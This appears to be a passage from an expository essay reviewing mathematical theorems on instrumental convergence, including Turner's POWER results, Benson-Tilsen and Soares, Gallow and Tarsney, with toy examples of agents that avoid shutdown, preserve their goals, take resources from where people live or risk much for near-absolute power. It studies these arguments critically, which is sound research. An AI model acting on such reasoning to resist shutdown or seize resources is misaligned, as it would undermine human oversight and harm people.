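The difficulty is that the length of a description depends on the language. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, examined a similar weighting, but of the environments an agent might be in rather than its goals. They measure the length of each description using a universal Turing machine, a theoretical computer that can run any program. For an agent that only predicts a sequence of symbols, switching machines changes the number of mistakes by at most a constant. They show that this guarantee doesn't hold for an agent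 that also acts.

One of Leike and Hutter's examples is a "dogmatic" weighting. For any policy that a computer could follow, including doing nothing, some universal machine gives a large weight to an environment that looks normal while the agent follows that policy, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. The agent keeps to the policy unless it expects very little reward from doing so, and so it never discovers that departing would not end its rewards. Another of their weightings makes all policies equally good for an agent with a finite lifetime. Leike and Hutter call these machines unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring the machine to be easy to simulate on some standard machine raises the same problem about which standard machine to choose.

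These theorems don't carry over directly to goals, but a goal's weight still depends on the language used to describe it. If a goal's description is 100 bits shorter in one language than in another, its weight can be about 10³⁰ times higher. When an agent predicts a sequence, evidence gradually corrects a poor initial weighting, but there is no such evidence for a claim about agents whose goals are completely unknown. Giving simpler goals more weight may well be more realistic than weighting all goals equally, but anyone who does so also has to justify their choice of language.

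A commenter on the essay suggested looking at the programs people would choose to get something done, which are more likely than random programs to have convergent goals. That is a sensible way to predict what AI systems will do, but the result would apply only to programs people choose, not to agents in general.

### How descriptions of outcomes affect the count

Treating outcomes equally also has a problem, because somebody has to decide what counts as one outcome. Suppose one option gives an agent outcome a, and the other lets it choose later among n other outcomes. If the utilities of all n + 1 outcomes are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, ties have probability zero and each outcome is equally likely to be the agent's favourite. The agent takes the first option only if a is its favourite, so it chooses the second with probability n/(n + 1). Gallow makes the same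 kind of comparison for an agent that can take today's prize or wait for later ones.

For instance, a machine can switch itself off now, or stay on and later paint a room red or blue. With three outcomes, it stays on with probability 2/3. But an observer who doesn't care about colour might count red and blue as one outcome, and the probability then falls to 1/2, though the machine hasn't changed. Another observer might notice that the machine can leave its arm in any of ten positions when it switches off, and count each as an outcome.

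| Description | Outcomes if it switches off | Outcomes if it stays on | Probability that it stays on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours counted separately | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Colours counted as one outcome | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Colours and arm positions counted separately | 10 | 2 | 1/6 |

Merging the two colours assumes that every agent values them equally. Counting them separately, with independent utilities, assumes that how much an agent likes a red room is unrelated to how much it would like a blue one. Neither assumption is very plausible. If the utilities are normally distributed and those of the two colours have a correlation of 0.5, the machine has about a 62 per cent chance of staying on, which is between the two simpler answers.

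Thorstad uses a larger version of this example against a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which implies that most ways of assigning rewards to states favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can move between but never leave. Each state could be a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem also implies that most assignments favour entering it. A defender of the theorem could accept this, but then designers could make agents harmless by offering them Dreamland. The defender could instead reply that a sensible agent would value Dreamland's states similarly because they are much alike. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but points out that it gives up the counting method that made shutdown look unattractive.

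Human categories can enter a calculation in this way even when it seems to contain no human preferences. People tend to separate outcomes that matter to them and group together those that don't. For example, we see many different outcomes in what an active machine might do, but little difference between switched-off machines. Repeating a count with the outcomes described differently is therefore a useful check for projection.

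A good reply to the example of the arm is to count every physical difference the agent can control, whether or not people find it interesting. By that count, a machine that stays on can usually control far more than one that is about to switch off. Dreamland is harder to dismiss, because an agent there still controls its own internal states, and even one gigabyte of memory has 2 to the power of 8 billion possible states. Anyone who treats those states as nearly equivalent, but changes to the outside world as important, is assuming something about what the agent wants.

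## What do the mathematical theorems on power-seeking prove?

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) examines, one agent at a time, when an agent would extract resources from a part of the world it doesn't care about. Most later theorems on instrumental convergence instead count the goals for which an action is best, so their results depend on how somebody has described the outcomes.

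### Resources in places the agent doesn't care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares divide the world into separate regions. At every step, the agent allocates its resources among the regions and takes one action in each. Its resources determine which actions it can take, and actions can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent knows exactly what every action will do, and it follows the plan with the highest total utility, which is the sum of the utilities it assigns to each region's final state.

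An agent is indifferent to a region if every state of that region has the same utility. A "cheap lunch" is a series of actions in a region that ties up resources only temporarily and yields new ones. Building solar panels is an example, since the panels eventually generate more energy than it took to make them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if the agent is indifferent to a region that offers a cheap lunch, and the new resources would let it do better elsewhere, then every optimal plan extracts resources from that region. The result also holds if the agent cares about the region a little, as long as the gain elsewhere exceeds the largest difference the region's state could make to the agent's utility.

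They illustrate this with a world made of bits. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to gain a unit of energy, and spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants 1s in the regions it cares about. Suppose it cares about a region containing two 0s and is indifferent to a region containing a 1 and a 0. If it leaves the other region alone, it can only burn one of its own 0s to flip the other, for a utility of 1. If it burns both bits in the other region, it can flip both of its own, for a utility of 2. Now suppose each 1 in the other region is worth 0.3 to the agent. Leaving that region alone then gives a utility of 1.3, which is still less than 2, so the agent burns it.

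Benson-Tilsen and Soares infer that a sufficiently powerful agent with no preferences about people would take resources from the places where people live, unless doing so used more resources than it gained. The agent would trade with people only if it gained more by trade than by force. Richer supplies elsewhere in space would not protect anyone, because the agent could take both.

The proof is sound, but its conclusion is close to its premises. If extra resources would help an agent, and it can get them without losing anything it values as much, it will get them. The theorem doesn't establish how many goals make extra resources helpful. The model also makes resources unusually attractive, because having more of them never reduces the agent's options and delay has no downside unless a clock is added to the world. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their agent is unrealistically good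 at planning and is not part of its world, so the model can represent self-preservation only crudely.

### POWER

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) try to show that keeping options open is best for most goals. They use a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that makes one choice after another. The model has a finite set of states, a list of actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. The agent always knows which state it is in. A reward function gives each state a number, and a policy specifies what the agent does in each state.

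A reward *t* steps from now is worth its full value times γ to the power of *t*, where γ is the discount rate. With γ at 0.5, a reward of 8 that is three steps away is worth 1 now. When γ is less than 1, an optimal policy earns the highest total discounted reward. When γ equals 1, it earns the highest long-run average reward per step, so a reward the agent receives only once makes no difference.

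Turner and colleagues define the POWER of a state *s* as

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward the agent would earn from *s* onwards under the best policy for the reward function R. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in that state and can't change it. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. The formula averages over many reward functions, weighted by a probability distribution that its user chooses.

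Take the earlier machine that can switch itself off or paint a room red or blue, and suppose that it must first go to a store for paint:

```
          +--> Off (permanent)
Start ----+
          +--> Store --+--> Red (permanent)
                       +--> Blue (permanent)
```

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. Once the machine is off, it receives the reward for Off at every step, which averages 1/2, so Off has a POWER of 1/2. From the store, the machine can choose the colour with the higher reward. The larger of two such numbers averages 2/3, so the store has a POWER of 2/3.

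### What "most" means

A machine that maximises average reward passes through the store only once, so only the three permanent states affect its choice. We can assign rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to these states in six ways:

| Off | Red | Blue | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Switch off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Switch off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |

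These six reward functions are permutations of one another, meaning they contain the same numbers in different orders. Four favour staying on and two favour switching off. From each function that favours switching off, we can make two that favour staying on by swapping the reward for Off with the reward for Red or Blue.

Turner and colleagues use "most" in a special sense. Most reward functions favour action A over action B if, for every reward function, at least as many of its permutations strictly favour A as strictly favour B. This count gives a probability only if we assume that all permutations of a reward function are equally likely. Tarsney makes the same assumption when he requires a distribution that favours no outcome over another.

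The theorem also requires a symmetry in the environment, meaning that the options after one action must contain a copy of the options after the other. We check this by looking for a way to swap pairs of states that turns every option in the smaller set into an option in the larger one. In the diagram, swapping Off with Red turns "stay off forever" into "stay red forever", which is available to a machine that stays on. That machine can also reach Blue, so staying on offers strictly more options.

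Turner and colleagues apply this to shutdown. An agent that maximises average reward tends not to settle permanently in any one state if it could settle in several others. It may pass through most states on its way elsewhere, but it can't leave a shutdown state, so it tends to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, letting a ghost catch the player leads to one final screen, while escaping leaves thousands of possibilities open.

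### Limits of the shutdown theorem

The proof about shutdown covers only average reward. When γ is below 1, the rewards collected on the way to a final state also matter. Suppose the machine has to visit two stores in a row before it can paint, and every state has a reward of 1 except for one, which has a reward of 0. If that state is Off, the machine should stay on. If it is either of the stores, the machine should switch off to avoid a step without reward. If it is any other state, the two choices are equally good. So two permutations of the rewards favour switching off and only one favours staying on. This example contradicts Thorstad's simplified account of the theorem, which extends the shutdown result to every discount rate.

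Even a very patient agent doesn't always go where POWER is highest. Turner and colleagues describe an environment where one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. With independent random rewards, the action leading to less POWER is optimal two thirds of the time. The agent can reach fewer states from the state with less POWER, but its favourite is usually among them, and going to the other state would be a detour.

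The theorem also doesn't cover money, land or social influence. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they don't prove it.

### Utility over whole histories

Turner later found that the tendency to stay on vanishes if an agent's utility can depend on its entire history of actions and observations. Suppose the machine in the diagram can still pull a left or a right lever after it switches off, though neither does anything. If only observable results matter, switching off leads to one outcome and staying on leads to two. But if the machine's utility can also depend on which lever it pulled, switching off leads to two outcomes as well. We can then pair each history that begins with switching off with one that begins with staying on. Swapping the utilities within each pair reverses the machine's preference, so equally many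 utility functions favor each choice.

Turner's own example is an agent that observes a grid of four black or white pixels and flips one pixel at each of 50 steps. If it flips the first pixel at the first step, it "dies", and its later actions have no effect. The share of permutations that favour survival depends on what the agent's utility is about:

| What utility depends on | Observations or histories open to a surviving agent | Share of permutations that favour survival or are indifferent |
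|---|---|---|
| Average reward, which depends on the final observation | 16 | At least 16/17 |
| The whole sequence of observations | About 3 × 10²⁹ | All but about one in 3 × 10²⁹ |
| The whole sequence of actions and observations | As many as for a dead agent | No tendency either way |

In the last case, Turner expects optimal behaviour to look like random twitching. The theorem needs a modest assumption about final goals, which is that agents care about the effects of their actions and not about the actions themselves. This excludes agents that care which disconnected lever they pull, which few people would deliberately build.

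Giving more weight to simple goals also weakens the argument from counting permutations. In a discussion of these results, one defender suggested that every utility function that favours death has many permutations that favour survival and are almost as simple. But specifying one permutation out of many takes extra information. Picking one out of 1,024 takes ten bits, and if every bit halves a goal's weight, the 1,024 permutations together may weigh no more than the original. The defender withdrew the claim. Simple goals may still favour survival, but counting permutations doesn't prove that they do.

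### Agents that don't maximise reward

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that the agent finds an optimal policy. It covers any procedure whose choices depend on adjustable settings, such as its training rewards. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if permuting its settings can always turn a choice from the first set into a choice from the second. If *n* different permutations do this, and they never produce the same settings twice, then at least *n* times as many settings lead to the second set as to the first.

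For example, suppose a procedure reads a number from 1 to 6 and picks death for 1 and survival for the rest. Swapping 1 with any of the other five numbers changes death to survival, so five times as many settings lead to survival. The theorem applies to this procedure even though it has no goals. It therefore covers much more than agents, and a result about "most settings" is not necessarily about what anything wants. The theorem doesn't apply to a procedure that picks death under every setting, because that procedure isn't retargetable.

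The prediction also depends on what the settings attach rewards to. Turner and Tadepalli discuss the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player can make five moves at the start. Suppose four of them are fatal and only climbing down a ladder is safe. If a program picks its first move by comparing rewards attached to the moves, at least four times as many settings lead it to choose a fatal move as lead it to choose the ladder. If it instead compares rewards for later observations, most settings lead it down the ladder, because a living player can reach many more observations.

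Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable learning methods to be more retargetable. DQN, an older method, never learns to leave the game's first room, so changing the rewards for items in other rooms can't make it fetch them. A method that explores well can learn to fetch either a key in the first room or a sword further away, depending on which has the higher reward. This is a plausible reason to expect stronger power-seeking tendencies in more capable systems, but Turner and Tadepalli present the extension to real-world agents as speculation.

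### Simulations with random rewards

An experiment in computer chess illustrates how random goals can favour having more options. Beal and Smith studied a program that assigned random values to board positions, and found that deeper searches consistently beat shallower ones. A line of play with more available moves leads to more positions, and so to more chances of finding a high random value. The program therefore tended to give its pieces room to move, which also helps to win at chess.

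Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, calculated POWER in gridworlds, which are simple simulations where an agent moves between cells. He drew an independent random reward for each cell, found the optimal policy, and repeated this for many reward functions. On a three-by-three grid, the centre had more POWER than the corners. In a maze, a short-sighted agent with a discount rate of 0.01 had the most POWER at junctions and the least at dead ends. A far-sighted agent with a discount rate of 0.99 had the most POWER in a few cells near the centre of the maze.

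Harris then put two agents in the same world, one representing a human and the other a more capable AI. Their goals didn't conflict on average, but they tended to compete over which states were useful. Preventing them from occupying the same cell increased conflict between far-sighted agents but reduced it between short-sighted ones.

These calculations confirm that POWER matches ordinary intuitions about having options, and they add an interaction between agents that the original theorems leave out. Harris drew the rewards at random and computed the best response to them, rather than observing AI systems choose their own goals. The simulations therefore have the same weakness as the theorems if real goals don't resemble independent random numbers.

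### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad raises three objections to using Turner and colleagues' theorem as evidence that AI systems will disempower humanity. One is that the theorem supports the wrong step of the argument. A tendency to avoid shutdown would help explain why people couldn't stop a system that was already doing something terrible, but it doesn't show that the system would have a reason to do it. POWER measures how well placed an agent is to achieve its goals, and even an agent that wants to save whales can seek it. Keeping options open also doesn't clearly require taking control from people. Thorstad cites Gallow's point that disempowering people could remove options, since it leaves fewer agents to interact with.

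Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model is a partial reply, because it deals directly with taking resources from places where people live. Thorstad's earlier working paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, lists it among the power-seeking theorems. But the model's conclusion about people applies to an agent that cares little or nothing about what happens to them, and whether AI systems will be like that is part of the dispute.

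Another objection, the Dreamland example, is that the same way of counting favours entering a large network of harmless states. Thorstad's most serious objection is that an agent acts on its own values, not on permutations of them. Suppose somebody would rather help an old woman cross the street than rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible actions increases the number of permutations in which she comes to harm, but doesn't make it more likely that this person could have grown up wanting to harm her. Similarly, an AI system's training may make some permutations of its values far less likely than others. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection, saying that designers usually try to specify a good reward function and that some permutations may be more likely than others in practice.

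### Trained agents

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) offers the most direct reply. It considers all the reward functions for which an agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal. Because training tests only the states that the agent visited, these functions can differ in any other state.

Suppose the trained agent is now in a new situation where it can shut down or continue, and from which it can't return to any state it saw in training. If a reward function favours shutting down, we can swap its reward for shutdown with its reward for another new state that the agent can visit repeatedly. The altered function still fits the training data but favours continuing. If *n* such states are available, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the reward functions that fit the training data favour avoiding shutdown, which is at least 90 per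 cent when there are nine states.

The proof assumes that the agent learns a goal, training picks this goal at random from the goals that fit its training, the agent is patient, and no reward is negative. The last condition matters because the agent receives the shutdown reward only once, so if all rewards were negative, shutting down early could limit its losses.

Random selection is the weakest of these assumptions. Krakovna and Kramar's own example is a program that learned to play the game CoinRun in levels where the coin was always at the far end. When researchers moved the coin, the program ignored it and ran to the end. It had learned the wrong goal, but it followed a pattern from training rather than acting as if the rewards of all the new states had been shuffled. The theorem weakens Thorstad's objection by showing that good behaviour in training leaves many goals possible, but it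 doesn't establish how likely each goal is, which the objection depends on.

Turner has also become more sceptical about applying the theorems. In his doctoral thesis, Turner (2022) wrote that because most possible goals conflict with ours, an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction". But in the same year, Turner and Tadepalli warned that a reward function may not describe a trained agent's goals. During training, rewards determine how a program adjusts the connections in a neural network. The trained network may do what earned rewards in training without trying to get more reward in new situations.

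In May 2023, Turner described his work on history-based utilities as technically correct but irrelevant in practice to making AI safe. He wrote that it had confused reward with utility, and that real policies are not optimal. He considered his later work with Tadepalli more realistic about the role of rewards. Tarsney is more optimistic about using convergence to predict behaviour, but mainly for agents that might gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

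## What would an agent with randomly chosen goals do?

The theorems by Turner and colleagues cover agents that collect rewards from the states they pass through. The philosophers Gallow and Tarsney let an agent care about any outcomes. Each represents ignorance of the agent's goals by drawing them at random, then works out what the agent would probably choose. Gallow concludes that most of the values on Bostrom's list are not convergent, while Tarsney concludes that power is convergent on several natural definitions. Their theorems are compatible. Their conclusions differ because they describe outcomes differently and consider different kinds of decision.

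### One-off choices

In Gallow's random draw, the utilities of different outcomes are independent and vary symmetrically around the same average, μ. Exact ties have probability zero.

Under these conditions, a random agent is as likely to prefer act A to act B as the reverse (Proposition 3). Any utility function can be reflected around μ, so that an outcome worth μ + 3 becomes worth μ − 3. The reflected function is as likely as the original, but it reverses every comparison between acts. So for every utility function that ranks A above B, there is an equally likely one that ranks B above A. This holds for any two acts with different expected consequences, even if A is stealing a thousand computers and B is leaving them alone.

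Even if a random agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts, it may not be equally likely to choose each of three or more. Suppose an agent can press one of three buttons. The first always brings about the same outcome. Each of the others has a 50 per cent chance of bringing about either of two outcomes, and no two buttons share an outcome. If the utilities are drawn independently from the same normal distribution, the first button is the best choice for about 37 per cent of random agents, and each of the others is best for about 32 per cent. This is because the expected utility of each of the other buttons is the average of two utilities, which tends to be closer to the mean than a single utility is. The first button's utility is therefore more often the highest or the lowest of the three, so it is also the worst choice for about 37 per cent of agents.

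This is an example of Gallow's Proposition 4. When utilities are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the expected utility of an act A varies across random agents with a standard deviation of

σ × √(Σ P(o given A)²), summed over all outcomes o.

The square root is 1 for an act with a certain outcome, about 0.71 for a fair coin toss, and 0.1 for an act that makes a hundred outcomes equally likely. Gallow says that an act with a larger square root leaves less to chance, and he proves that such acts are more likely to be chosen, other things being equal. Each agent maximises expected utility, and the pattern appears only across many agents with different goals, so it is not the same as disliking risk.

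Gallow doubts that this bias supports Bostrom's list. An agent can't foresee every choice it will make after improving its mind, so self-improvement may leave more to chance. A new and disruptive agent may also make the future harder to predict if it survives than if it is destroyed. Eliminating humanity might make later history more predictable, but whether the attempt succeeded could depend on how people responded. The bias is also too small to make any particular act likely when the agent has many to choose from. People asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

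Under Proposition 5, a random agent choosing among *n* acts has at least a 1/2^(*n* − 1) chance of choosing any given one. That is 25 per cent for three acts, 12.5 per cent for four and about 0.1 per cent for eleven. An act has an even chance of beating each of its *n* − 1 rivals. Beating some of them is a sign that the agent likes the act, which can only raise its chance of beating the rest, so multiplying the even chances together gives a lower limit. An act comes close to this limit if it spreads its probability over so many outcomes that its expected utility is almost exactly μ, because it is then the best choice only if every rival falls below μ.

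Propositions 4 and 5 assume what Gallow calls a grand world decision, in which the description of each outcome includes the act that led to it. Proposition 3 doesn't need this assumption.

### Choices made in several steps

Resources and self-improvement are supposed to help an agent later, so a model of a single choice leaves out much of the reason to pursue them. Gallow therefore also considers two kinds of agents that make a sequence of choices. A resolute agent picks the best complete plan at the start and sticks to it, even if abandoning it later would have a higher expected utility. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will want to do at each later stage and plans around that.

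In his example, an agent wants only paperclips, and a perfect predictor has already given it 100 if it predicted that the agent would later hand one back. The agent treats its own choices as evidence. While it doesn't know the prediction, handing one back is good news, because it means the agent received the 100. Once it knows, handing one back only loses it a paperclip. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would then refuse, so it gives up 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction, hands one back and ends up with 9. A resolute agent learns the prediction, still hands one back as planned and ends up with 99. A sophisticated agent would do equally well if it could bind its future self to hand one back.

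In "Take or Wait", an agent can take today's prize and end the game, or wait for tomorrow's. If there are five prizes, one a day, there are five plans, each ending with a different prize and each equally likely to be the best. Four of them begin with waiting, so a random agent has an 80 per cent chance of waiting on the first day. With a hundred prizes, the chance is 99 per cent. Gallow shows that resolute and sophisticated agents both have this bias towards waiting, the resolute agent because more of its plans begin with waiting, and the sophisticated agent because it compares today's prize with the best of all the later ones.

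Proposition 3 still holds here, so an agent is as likely to prefer taking the first prize to waiting for the second as the other way round. But we can't tell what the agent will do first from this comparison between two complete plans. The same is true of technology or resources. If a better tool gives an agent many more results to choose from, most random agents may start by acquiring it, even if no single plan that uses the tool is more likely than not to be preferred to a plan that doesn't.

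Gallow finds a similar bias towards keeping the same desires. Suppose an agent can either keep its desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make it choose *a*. If random agents care only about which of the two they get, the half that prefer *b* have reason to keep their desires, and the half that prefer *a* are indifferent. If an agent also cares whether its desires change, there are three possible results: keeping them and getting *a*, keeping them and getting *b*, and changing them and getting *a*. When the utilities of all three come from the same distribution, the agent keeps its desires two thirds of the time.

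Gallow considers this the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, and he expects the same reasoning to apply to many other decisions. The result is compatible with the argument in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require goal preservation, because agents with random goals can tend to preserve them even if rationality doesn't require each agent to do so.

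### Why more choices don't always favour survival

An agent biased towards having more choices will not always try to stay alive, even though a dead agent makes no choices. In Gallow's example, an agent can either take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives the round, it faces the same choice again.

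Suppose the game allows up to ten rounds. The agent then has eleven plans, from playing no rounds to playing all ten, and ten of them begin with roulette. Gallow assumes the agent is equally likely to choose each plan, so it probably plays. A choice that might lead to more choices can therefore be more dangerous than one that leads to none.

His supposition exaggerates the effect, because plans with more rounds leave more to chance. If the utilities are independent and normally distributed, a random agent plays the first round about 64 per cent of the time when the game allows two rounds, and only about three quarters of the time when there is no limit. The result also depends on treating safety after one round and safety after two as different outcomes. If the agent cares only about whether it ends up alive or dead, half of random agents prefer life and take the safe option at once, while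 the other half prefer death and keep playing.

### Power as a range of lotteries

Tarsney represents a decision as a tree. At some branching points the agent chooses a branch, and at others each branch has a fixed probability of occurring. Every path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. A strategy specifies what the agent will do wherever it has a choice. Once the agent has a strategy, only chance affects the outcome, so each strategy produces a "lottery", a list of outcomes with their probabilities. At any point in the tree, the agent can choose among the lotteries produced by the strategies available from there.

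Tarsney defines power as the ability to bring about a wide range of lotteries. He gives four definitions of when one position in a tree, X, offers more power than another, Y, and asks which of three grades of convergence each definition satisfies. Convergence is weak if a random agent is at least as likely to choose X as Y, strict if it is more likely to choose X, and absolute if it chooses X with probability 1. An indifferent agent picks at random. The result must hold for every probability distribution that meets his three conditions for random goals.

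| Definition | X offers more power than Y if | Strongest grade it satisfies |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers every lottery that Y does, and at least one more | Strict |
| Interiority | X offers every lottery that Y does, along with every lottery close to one of those | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | X would include all of Y's lotteries, and more, if some of the outcomes in Y swapped labels | Weak |
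| Permuted interiority | The same swap would place all of Y's lotteries in the interior of X's set | Strict |

The proof for inclusion (Proposition 1) first notes that no agent can do worse by choosing X, because it can still do anything that Y allows. It then shows that for any lottery only X offers, some utility function ranks that lottery above everything in Y. Since an agent can randomise between strategies, the lotteries in Y form a solid shape without dents, and by a theorem in geometry, a flat surface can always separate such a shape from a point outside it. That surface determines a utility function that ranks the extra lottery highest. Slightly different utility functions do so too, and together they have a positive probability. So some random agents definitely choose X, none strictly prefer Y, and the indifferent ones divide evenly.

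The proof for interiority (Proposition 2) starts with the agent's favourite lottery in Y. Because X also offers every lottery close to this one, the agent can move a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. Unless it values all outcomes equally, this makes it better off, so it chooses X. For example, suppose Y gives a one-third chance of each of three outcomes, and X lets the agent move one percentage point of probability from any outcome to any other. An agent that prefers one outcome to another does better with X, because it can move that point to the outcome it prefers.

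These results also apply to the risks an agent would take to gain power. If X is better than Y by inclusion, some agents will accept a small risk of a bad outcome to reach X. If X is better by interiority, every agent that isn't completely indifferent will accept such a risk if it is small enough.

### Survival, information and resources

Tarsney applies his first two definitions to three familiar candidates. A destroyed agent can no longer affect anything, so destruction offers only one lottery, which is whatever would happen without the agent. He assumes that a surviving agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, so survival offers that lottery and usually many others. He adds that survival typically also meets the stricter definition, interiority, unless the lottery that follows destruction lies exactly on the edge of what the survivor can bring about.

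Similarly, an agent that makes an observation before acting can ignore what it learns and do what it would have done anyway, so it keeps all its original lotteries. It may also gain others by letting its action depend on what it observes. This argument assumes that the information is free, as does the mathematician I. J. Good's theorem that such information never has negative value.

Resources such as money, energy and computing power could satisfy interiority by increasing an agent's chances of success at whatever it tries. Tarsney admits that this connection is weaker, because few resources help with every goal.

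The first two definitions are also very demanding. Most real choices close off some possibilities and open others. A person who spends years building a company may become able to do many things, but can't also spend those years at home, so neither life includes all the lotteries of the other.

The permuted definitions cover more cases by ignoring which outcomes an agent can bring about and considering only how much influence it has. But extra influence doesn't always attract more agents. In an example based on Tarsney's, a machine can go up or down:

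| Option | Red room | Blue room | White room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, first lottery | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, second lottery | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Swapping red and blue turns the "up" lottery into the first "down" lottery, so going down counts as offering more power under permuted inclusion. But both "down" lotteries shift probability from red to blue. An agent goes down if it prefers blue to red and up if it prefers red to blue, so a randomly chosen agent is equally likely to do either. The second "down" lottery benefits only agents that would have gone down anyway. This is why permuted inclusion is only weakly convergent (Proposition 3).

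Permuted interiority rules out such cases and is strictly convergent (Proposition 4), but individual agents can still be exceptions. Suppose Y gives a 60 per cent chance of a blue room and 20 per cent chances of red and white. X gives a 60 per cent chance of red and 20 per cent chances of the other two, but lets the agent move up to five percentage points between any two colours. A random agent is more likely to choose X. An agent that strongly prefers blue still chooses Y, because five points of influence can't make up for X's much lower chance of blue.

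### Why power can't rank every position

Tarsney's Proposition 5 shows that no complete ranking, meaning one that compares every pair of positions, can be convergent, even weakly. This includes a natural ranking he considers, which takes the highest probability that the agent could give each possible event and averages these probabilities over all events.

His proof compares two kinds of influence. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving each of the others at 1/12.

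| Agent | Expected utility if it rules out an outcome | Expected utility if it boosts an outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 11/12 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and nine are worth 0 | 1/9 | 1/4 |

The easy-to-please agent only needs to avoid a single bad outcome, while the hard-to-please agent wants the best possible chance of a single good one. Tarsney's three conditions don't settle how many outcomes an agent finds satisfactory, so a probability distribution made up almost entirely of either type can satisfy them. We therefore need to know more about the distribution to predict which position a random agent would probably choose.

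Not knowing an agent's goals seriously limits what we can predict about it. Even someone who is sure that an agent wants influence may not know whether it wants to prevent disasters or pursue one remarkable success.

### Near-absolute power

Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, avoids this problem. Easy-to-please and hard-to-please agents could both use it to get their favourite outcome, so no expected-utility maximiser would prefer any other position. Tarsney doubts that any real agent could have absolute power, but he shows that nearly absolute power would be almost as attractive, because small changes in the available lotteries make only small differences to expected utility.

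How much an agent would risk for such power depends on what it can expect without it. Suppose an agent's utilities for ten outcomes are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and it will get one of them at random unless it gains absolute power. Its expected utility is 0.5, and absolute power would raise this to 1. It would therefore seek absolute power even if the attempt had almost a 50 per cent chance of leading to its worst outcome. But if its expected utility without power were already 0.9, it would accept only a risk below 10 per cent.

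Tarsney infers that convergence is most useful for predicting agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. It is less useful for predicting agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful have rivals and seeking power is risky and can mean giving up a carefree private life. He doesn't argue that the goals of real AI systems will resemble a random draw, and he allows that such systems might predictably have little interest in power.

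Power in his sense doesn't always come at other people's expense, either. He imagines a group ordering a pizza where everyone is so deferential that they would accept whatever toppings anyone suggested, so each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes something to fight over when agents want different things and won't give way.

### One choice in both frameworks

The two approaches are easiest to compare on a single decision. A machine in a white room can either let somebody demolish it or survive. If it chooses demolition, the room stays white. If it survives, it can leave the room white or paint it red or blue.

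Suppose, as Tarsney's treatment of survival implies, that only the colour of the room matters. Assuming no ties, two thirds of random agents like red or blue best and choose to survive. The remaining third like white best and can have a white room either way, so they are indifferent and pick at random. The probability of survival is 2/3 + 1/6 = 5/6, and no agent strictly prefers demolition.

In Gallow's framework, a white room after demolition and a white room with the machine still in it are different outcomes with independent utilities. That makes four outcomes, one of which results from demolition. If all four utilities come from the same distribution, a random agent leaves the machine intact with probability 3/4 and strictly prefers demolition with probability 1/4.

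The table extends the comparison to other versions of the choice. The last row uses a normal distribution for Gallow's figure.

| Result of demolition | What a survivor can choose | Survival if only colour matters | Survival if the choice is part of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | White only | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| White | White or red | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| White | White, red or blue | 5/6 | 3/4 |
| White, red or blue, each equally likely | White, red or blue | 1 | About 0.81 |

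The frameworks give similar odds in most of these cases. They differ most in the last row, where survival is better by interiority. If only colour matters, every agent with a favourite colour would rather survive and choose it. If making the choice is also part of the outcome, almost a fifth of agents would rather be demolished and leave the colour to chance.

This difference arises from whether an agent that survives can still reach every outcome it could have reached by being demolished. If it can, survival never requires a sacrifice. Under Gallow's way of describing outcomes it can't, because some outcomes include the agent's own demolition.

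His assumption that the utilities are independent then makes the difference as important as possible. Under this assumption, an agent's utilities for two white rooms are no more closely related than its utilities for a white room and a red one. An agent might care somewhat about its own survival, but if it likes white rooms, it would probably like both. As the correlation between the two white rooms' utilities approaches 1, the probability of survival in the third row rises from 3/4 towards 5/6, the figure for agents that care only about colour. In the last row, a similar correlation for every colour raises the probability from about 0.81 towards 1.

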